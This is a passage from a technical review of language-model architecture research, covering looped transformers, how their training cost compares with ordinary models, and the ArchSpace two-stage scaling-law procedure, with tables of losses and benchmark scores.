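| Ordinary, 24 layers | 24 | 9.49 | 35.0% | 66.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% |
| Ordinary, 12 layers | 12 | 9.98 | 32.7% | 64.7% | 32.3% | 51.3% |
| LoopFormer, 3 layers, 8 passes | 24 | 10.28 | 32.3% | 63.3% | 32.7% | 51.9% |
| Plain loop, 3 layers, 8 passes | 24 | 10.91 | 30.5% | 63.2% | 31.7% | 49.8% |
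| LoopFormer, 3 layers, 4 passes | 12 | 11.12 | 31.0% | 63.1% | 31.8% | 53.4% |
| Ordinary, 6 layers | 6 | 11.13 | 30.5% | 62.5% | 31.1% | 48.5% |

At equal compute, the ordinary 24-layer model beats both looped models on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC. The looped models could still do better than an ordinary model with the same loss. A straight line between the ordinary 6-layer and 12-layer models, plotted by loss and score, estimates an ordinary model's score at a given loss. With eight passes, LoopFormer is 0.2 points above the line on HellaSwag, 0.8 below it on PIQA and 0.8 above it on ARC. The plain looped model, the kind Saunshi and colleagues trained, is within half a point of the line on all three. These gaps are small enough that they could easily be noise.

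In the last two rows, the perplexities are almost equal and LoopFormer's average over the paper's ten tests is a full point higher, but nearly nine tenths of that lead comes from WinoGrande and the 100 items of COPA. On WinoGrande, these two models have the highest and lowest of the 17 scores in the main table, and the scores vary about as much as they would if every model were guessing. On HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC, LoopFormer's lead is between 0.5 and 0.7 points.

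LoopFormer also takes about 1.5 times as much compute to train as the other models, because each training step runs two series of passes. Cutting its training to compensate raised its perplexity with eight passes from 10.28 to 10.71 and lowered its HellaSwag score to 32.0%.

The later *T-LoopFormer* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets each token have its own number of passes, with an average of 3.69 out of a possible eight. Its three-layer model reached a perplexity of 20.13 on educational web pages, about the same as the 20.17 of an ordinary 24-layer model. Both models scored 66.3% on PIQA. The looped model scored 33.7% on HellaSwag against the ordinary model's 34.8%, 39.2% on ARC-Easy against 38.8%, and 28.0% on ARC-Challenge against 27.8%. If these figures are right, they again show models with about equal loss getting about equal scores on the suite.

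There are reasons to doubt the ARC results. At the smallest compute budget, the ordinary six-layer model scores 31.2% on ARC-Challenge, higher than the 24-layer one. All five ARC-Challenge scores that can be compared at that budget are also within 0.4 points of the earlier paper's averages over Easy and Challenge, even though Yu and colleagues trained on different text. The two columns may have been mixed up. Someone should rerun the evaluation before relying on these results.

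Neither paper repeats the tests on maths problems or reasoning primitives, and both used a tenth as much training text as Saunshi and colleagues. Looped models might pull ahead on the suite with longer training. The simpler explanation is that the suite, like closed-book questions, mostly tests stored knowledge, and a model with fewer parameters stores less of it. Saunshi and colleagues found that scores on closed-book questions followed loss whether or not the model was looped.

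### Is looping worth its training cost?

Each extra pass uses compute during training as well as in use. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to comparing a looped model with an ordinary one of the same size, because looping a model $N$ times multiplies its training compute by about $N$, and the same compute could train an ordinary model with $N$ times the parameters. By this standard, Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and 32 passes, should be compared with an ordinary model of 112 billion parameters.

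The 24-layer baseline in Saunshi and colleagues' study uses as much compute as the looped models. Averaged over the 15 tasks other than the primitives, it scored 26.0. The 12-layer model looped twice scored 26.5, and the other looped models scored between 20.4 and 25.0. These results don't favour looping for someone who has a fixed training budget and wants a generally capable model.

Gao and colleagues respond with a looped model that is designed around training cost. Their Loopie models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and each token uses only a few of them. The ordinary rival has 30 billion parameters, of which a token uses about 3 billion. They turned it into a looped model as follows:

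1. Halve the number of stored layers from 48 to 24 and run each layer twice in a row before moving to the next. The amount of computation stays the same.
2. Use the memory this saves to process twice as many sequences at once on each chip, which makes training run faster.
3. Spend the time saved on a bigger model, with 27 layers instead of 24 and a width of 2,304 instead of 2,048.

The looped model has 20 billion parameters, and each training step takes about as long as a step of the ordinary model. Both models were trained on 800 billion tokens. The looped model was behind at first, but it overtook the ordinary one after roughly 600 billion and stayed ahead. Looped models also did better than ordinary ones at four smaller sizes.

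Whether this answers the objection depends on how one measures cost. The two models take equal time on the same hardware, but the looped one does more arithmetic:

$$\frac{27 \times 2 \times 2304^2}{48 \times 2048^2} \approx 1.42$$

Equal time is a sensible standard for a laboratory that pays for chips by the hour, but a 42% advantage is a serious confound for a researcher who wants to know whether looping makes better use of the same computation. Gao and colleagues state that they don't claim equal computation. They also haven't matched the computation needed to run the finished models.

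The scores are hard to interpret because Gao and colleagues report these comparisons as an average over eight tests, without validation loss. The eight include HellaSwag, WinoGrande and both parts of ARC, but also MMLU and BoolQ, where scores can jump without any gain in knowledge. Scores for each test would show whether the looped model leads on all eight.

The first few extra passes help the most. Gao and colleagues compared extra passes with extra stored layers and found that the second pass brought the largest benefit, so they stopped at two. When Saunshi and colleagues looped a four-layer block up to 12 times, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the total depth, so each doubling of the compute added about the same number of points.

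### Why architecture seemed not to matter

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that Transformers and Mamba models with equal loss did about equally well on test answers. They suggested that today's language models may share similar biases, meaning tendencies to learn some kinds of solution more readily than others. Looping appears to introduce a different bias, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to because they come from different kinds of test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the suite and similar short tests, and looped models also score about what their loss predicts on the suite. Looped models did better than their loss predicts on passages, word problems and letter assignments, which the study didn't include.

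The penalised model has the same loss, training data and architecture as its baseline, so its different test scores are harder to reconcile with the idea that loss and training data determine them. The penalty changed the kind of solution that training found. Saunshi and colleagues report that an earlier method called stacking, which starts with a shallow model and deepens it during training by copying layers, also improved reasoning at the same perplexity. Copying layers, looping them and penalising their differences all make layers resemble one another, which may explain the gains in reasoning.

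A researcher testing a looped design could therefore keep the suite as a check on stored knowledge and add a few tasks that supply all the necessary information in the prompt. Problems that assign values to letters are easy to generate in large numbers, which removes most of the error that comes from a short test. Adding one step at a time would separate the ability to look up a value from the ability to work one out. The comparison should include both an ordinary model at the same loss and one at the same compute. The same-loss model can be an earlier checkpoint of the baseline, provided its learning rate has also been lowered to the final value.

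## ArchSpace: a two-stage procedure for judging a new architecture

Most architecture comparisons cover only one or two model sizes, and the researchers decide for themselves how carefully to tune each model. Shanghai AI Laboratory and partner universities published ArchSpace in November 2026 in an attempt to standardise these comparisons. A researcher first measures a new design's loss at five small training budgets, then trains one larger model and runs benchmarks on it. The public record of each proposal includes failed trials, which makes it harder to report only the settings where the new design did better.

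### Stage one: loss at five budgets

The budgets range from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, or floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. If a model needs $M$ FLOPs to train on one token and sees $D$ tokens, its total compute is $C = MD$. The same budget can therefore pay for a large model and little text, or a small model and a lot of text. Wang and colleagues got these losses for the Qwen3.5 design with 10^19 FLOPs:

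| Parameters | Training tokens | Best loss |
|---|---|---|
| 93 million | 14.8 billion | 3.212 |
| 202 million | 6.7 billion | 3.085 |
| 407 million | 3.4 billion | 3.035 |
| 736 million | 1.9 billion | 3.060 |
| 1.21 billion | 1.2 billion | 3.116 |
| 1.79 billion | 0.8 billion | 3.184 |

At this budget, the best model size is about 400 million parameters. A comparison at one fixed size could test one architecture near its best size and the other far from it.

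The next step is to fit a scaling law, a curve that relates loss to compute. The simplest version is

$$\hat{L}(C) = L_\infty + \alpha\, C^{-\gamma}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A new design counts as an improvement if no existing design reaches a lower loss for the same compute. The loss is an average over eleven collections of text, including Wikipedia, Reddit and computer code.

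Researchers can choose among three levels of effort. At the lowest, they do one run per budget with the baseline's settings. At the next, they also try four to six model sizes at each budget. At the highest, they also tune the learning rate and the batch size (the number of tokens processed between updates), for example on a four-by-four grid.

### Why benchmarks come second, and only for finished runs

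Stage one uses loss because it takes little compute to measure and is easy to predict. One run at each of the five budgets takes 1.44 × 10^20 FLOPs in total, about a tenth of what stage two uses for a single model. Many benchmark scores are still at chance in models this small, while loss already follows a smooth curve. Wang and colleagues checked their curves on four larger runs, which used up to about ten times the largest budget, and every prediction was within 0.5% of the measured loss.

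In stage two, a model with about a billion parameters trains on roughly 150 billion tokens in sequences of up to 8,000 tokens, then on 10 billion more in sequences of up to 64,000. This stage tests whether the gain survives much longer training and leads to better answers. Wang and colleagues cite OlmPool (Bertsch et al., 2026), which found that results on short texts poorly predict how well a model handles long ones, so long inputs need their own tests.

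The procedure compares only finished runs because their ranking can change when the learning rate falls. The rate stays at its peak for most of training and falls over the last 20% of updates. Large steps probably keep carrying the parameters past good values, so a run with a high peak rate looks worse than it is until the steps shrink. In one set of eleven Qwen3.5 runs, a run with a peak rate of 0.003 ranked eighth on loss before the rate fell and first afterwards. A run with the same batch size and a peak rate of 0.0008 went from first to last. Two architectures that suit different learning rates could swap places in the same way.

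### Eleven runs of one architecture

Those eleven runs used the same design and text, and differed only in learning rate and batch size. The score is the mean of four groups of tests from the Base Main suite. One of these groups, GenQA, includes HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

| Peak learning rate | Batch size | Loss | Score | Maths | Science, multiple-choice | Other multiple-choice | GenQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
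| 0.003 | 4 million | 2.4878 | 27.9 | 3.2 | 27.0 | 28.8 | 52.6 |
| 0.005 | 8 million | 2.4920 | 27.5 | 2.8 | 26.7 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| 0.002 | 4 million | 2.4933 | 27.4 | 2.7 | 25.7 | 28.8 | 52.3 |
| 0.004 | 4 million | 2.4941 | 28.0 | 2.9 | 27.4 | 29.4 | 52.4 |
| 0.002 | 2 million | 2.4958 | 27.6 | 2.9 | 25.6 | 29.5 | 52.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 million | 2.4969 | 27.3 | 2.9 | 25.4 | 28.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.003 | 8 million | 2.4985 | 27.4 | 2.8 | 26.3 | 28.6 | 51.7 |
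| 0.0008 | 2 million | 2.5004 | 27.3 | 2.6 | 26.0 | 28.8 | 51.8 |
| 0.001 | 4 million | 2.5055 | 27.1 | 2.6 | 26.4 | 28.0 | 51.6 |
| 0.001 | 2 million | 2.5088 | 26.9 | 2.6 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 52.0 |
| 0.0008 | 4 million | 2.5120 | 27.1 | 2.5 | 26.7 | 28.6 | 50.5 |

All the losses are within 1% of the lowest. Across the table as a whole, loss and task scores tend to favour the same recipes, although Wang and colleagues write that they favour different ones. Their claim does fit one comparison, in which the run with the lowest loss scored 27.9 and another run scored 28.0.

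Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between a run's places in two rankings of $n$ runs,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Ranking the runs from lowest to highest loss and from best to worst score gives $\sum d_i^2 = 32.5$ and a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. With only eleven runs, the uncertainty is large (a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.96), but runs with lower loss clearly tended to score higher, even over this narrow range.

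The 0.1-point gap comes entirely from the multiple-choice groups, where the top scorer led the lowest-loss run by 0.4 and 0.6 points. It trailed that run by 0.3 on maths and 0.2 on GenQA. The leads are probably noise, because guessing would score about 25% on the science group and 28% on the other, and a model this small can't yet reliably answer with a letter, as the questions require. On maths and GenQA, the lowest-loss run scored best of all eleven. The rank correlation with loss was 0.78 on maths and 0.82 on GenQA, but only 0.34 and 0.11 on the multiple-choice groups.

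Changing the random seed can move an average score by more than 0.1. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter model's average on another set of tests ranged from 54.0 to 54.5 across three seeds.

Wang and colleagues also compared the lowest-loss run with two close rivals on seven measures outside Base Main, and it did not come first on any of them. If the three runs were equally good and the measures independent, that would happen about 6% of the time. Four of the measures were ARC-Challenge and parts of MMLU, where scores lay between 24.6% and 30.0%, and on two others the winning margin was 0.003 bits per byte or less. Only a test of basic coding skills showed a sizeable gap, 64.3% against 60.7%. That gap is a reason to look at coding separately, but it is weak evidence of a general conflict between low loss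 and ability.

### How tuning can imitate a better architecture

Stage one's fitted laws predicted that the best learning rate for this model, with batches of four million tokens, would be about 0.0008. The run at that rate finished with the highest loss of the eleven, 0.024 above the lowest. If a researcher had used it as the baseline and presented the run at 0.003 as a new architecture, the reported gain would have been nearly as large as Mamba-3's lead of 0.026 over the transformer, even though both runs used the same architecture.

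Lourie and colleagues found that small models are especially sensitive to tuning. They trained thousands of transformers with between 4 and 268 million parameters, choosing settings such as the learning rate at random. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger. Even then, if tokens average 4.5 characters, the loss per token could be about 0.3 above the best, roughly ten times Mamba-3's lead.

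A simple case shows how unequal effort creates a false gain. Suppose random settings give losses spread evenly between the best possible value $\alpha$ and a worse value $\beta$. The best of $m$ tries then misses $\alpha$, on average, by

$$\frac{\beta-\alpha}{m+1}$$

If $\beta - \alpha$ is 0.1, the best of four tries falls short of $\beta$ by 0.020 on average, and the best of 99 tries by 0.001. A researcher who tries a new design 99 times and an equally good baseline four times would report a gain of about 0.019.

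Lourie and colleagues then applied thorough tuning to an old question about where a transformer should normalise, or rescale, the numbers passing between its layers. If $f$ is a layer and $N$ the rescaling, the two designs turn an input $x$ into

$$\text{post-norm: } N(x + f(x)), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x + f(N(x))$$

The original transformer used post-norm, which was hard to train reliably. Other researchers proposed pre-norm in 2018, but an influential 2019 study found post-norm better for translating between languages with plenty of training text. In 2020, a theoretical analysis largely settled the question in favour of pre-norm.

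Lourie and colleagues tried 128 settings for pre-norm at each of three model sizes (4, 34 and 134 million parameters). Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried about 510 settings at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. The whole experiment used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. Pre-norm reached lower losses than post-norm for the same compute over the sizes they tested. Many post-norm settings clustered at a clearly worse loss, even in the larger models.

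Giving both designs the same few tuning attempts would probably have exaggerated pre-norm's advantage, because the result would have mixed how well post-norm can perform with how hard its good settings are to find. Being easier to tune is a real benefit, but it doesn't mean that pre-norm can reach a lower loss.

ArchSpace supplies baselines that Wang and colleagues have already tuned, so a new design can't win just because the baseline had poor settings. The comparison may now favor the baseline instead. At the level of stage one that uses the least compute, the new design is trained with the baseline's learning rate and batch size, so a good design that needs different ones could fail.

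### Qwen3.5 against OLMo3

ArchSpace's two baselines both use full attention in every fourth layer. In the other layers, Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size state as Mamba does. OLMo3 uses sliding-window attention, in which a token can look back over only the last 4,096 tokens. For stage one, Wang and colleagues tuned both designs over the same learning rates and batch sizes:

| Budget in FLOPs | Qwen3.5, best loss | OLMo3, best loss | Measured gap | Gap between fitted curves |
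|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.474 | 3.517 | 0.043 | 0.050 |
| 3 × 10^18 | 3.255 | 3.298 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| 10^19 | 3.035 | 3.084 | 0.049 | 0.044 |
| 3 × 10^19 | 2.877 | 2.908 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| 10^20 | 2.713 | 2.747 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| 10^21 | | | | 0.002 |

Qwen3.5 led at every budget. At 10^20 FLOPs, OLMo3 would need roughly 30% more compute to catch up.

The fitted curves imply that the lead nearly disappears at 10^21, but this prediction is uncertain. In the larger test runs, the predictions were slightly too high for Qwen3.5 and slightly too low for OLMo3. Correcting each curve by the error in its largest test run widens the gap to about 0.02. An error of 0.5% is small for a forecast of loss, but at this loss it amounts to 0.012, which matters when the architectures differ by 0.03.

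Lourie and colleagues had the same problem. Curves they fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged further out, where the forecast depends mostly on the estimate of $L_\infty$. They also forecast that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm when they fitted a separate $L_\infty$ for each design, but not when they fitted a shared one.

These are the stage-two results. Except in the last row, they come from before the long-context training.

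| | Qwen3.5 | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 2.488 | 2.537 |
| HellaSwag | 62.8% | 58.9% |
| WinoGrande | 73.5% | 71.8% |
| RULER, 4K tokens | 65.1 | 69.4 |
| RULER, 8K tokens | 58.4 | 51.9 |
| RULER, 16K tokens | 34.0 | 7.9 |
| RULER, 64K tokens | 17.5 | 2.7 |
| RULER, 64K tokens, after long-context training | 57.0 | 36.1 |

The HellaSwag lead is several times its standard error, while the WinoGrande lead is about one standard error. But the two models weren't compared on equal terms. OLMo3 has fewer parameters than Qwen3.5 (1.0 billion against 1.2 billion) and used about 16% less compute. Wang and colleagues tuned the training settings for Qwen3.5 and reused them for OLMo3, and they ran the two finished models with different software. They therefore focus on how each model changed between training stages.

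These disadvantages could explain much of the 0.05 gap in loss. The fitted curves suggest that the difference in compute accounts for about 0.015, and in the Qwen3.5 sweep, poor settings raised the loss by up to 0.024. Stage one is therefore the better evidence that Qwen3.5 reaches a lower loss.

The RULER ranking depends on input length. OLMo3 was ahead at 4K tokens, probably because its sliding windows still covered nearly the whole input. It fell far behind beyond 8K, the longest input it had trained on. Its recall may be weaker at those lengths, but the two designs also encode token positions differently, which alone can make a model fail on unfamiliar lengths. Long-context training raised OLMo3's 64K score from 2.7 to 36.1, so much of the early failure came from a lack of training on long inputs. A gap of 21 points remained, far more than the differences on HellaSwag and WinoGrande would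 suggest.

### Seeds and tests at chance

ArchSpace is much stricter than a comparison at a single size. A gain has to hold across several budgets, and then in a model trained on about ten times as much text per parameter. However, the procedure doesn't require repeated runs, and the baseline results come from one run per setting.

For loss, one run may often be enough. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three different samples of text. The standard deviation of the loss was between 0.0002 and 0.0032, depending on the settings, and the same batch size was best every time. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a larger standard deviation, 0.008, for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens. Even with that much noise, the 0.034 gap between Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 at 10^20 FLOPs would be about three standard errors,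 but confirming a gain of 0.01 would take more runs.

Benchmark scores need repeated runs more, and pairing the runs can reduce the compute this takes. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* tested whether a model benefits from training briefly on artificial strings of brackets before ordinary text, comparing models with and without this step on each seed. The baseline's average varied by 0.5 points between seeds, but the gain varied by only 0.2 (1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points). Two different architectures can't share all their starting values, but they can be trained on the same text in the same order, which may give some of the same benefit.

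When models score at chance, as on ARC and PIQA after stage-two pretraining, using cloze format or measuring bits per byte on the correct answers would help, but more seeds won't. Ettinger and colleagues used bits per byte to choose training text with models of 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens. Those models are smaller than any in ArchSpace's first stage, so researchers could start measuring performance on test questions in that stage, alongside validation loss.
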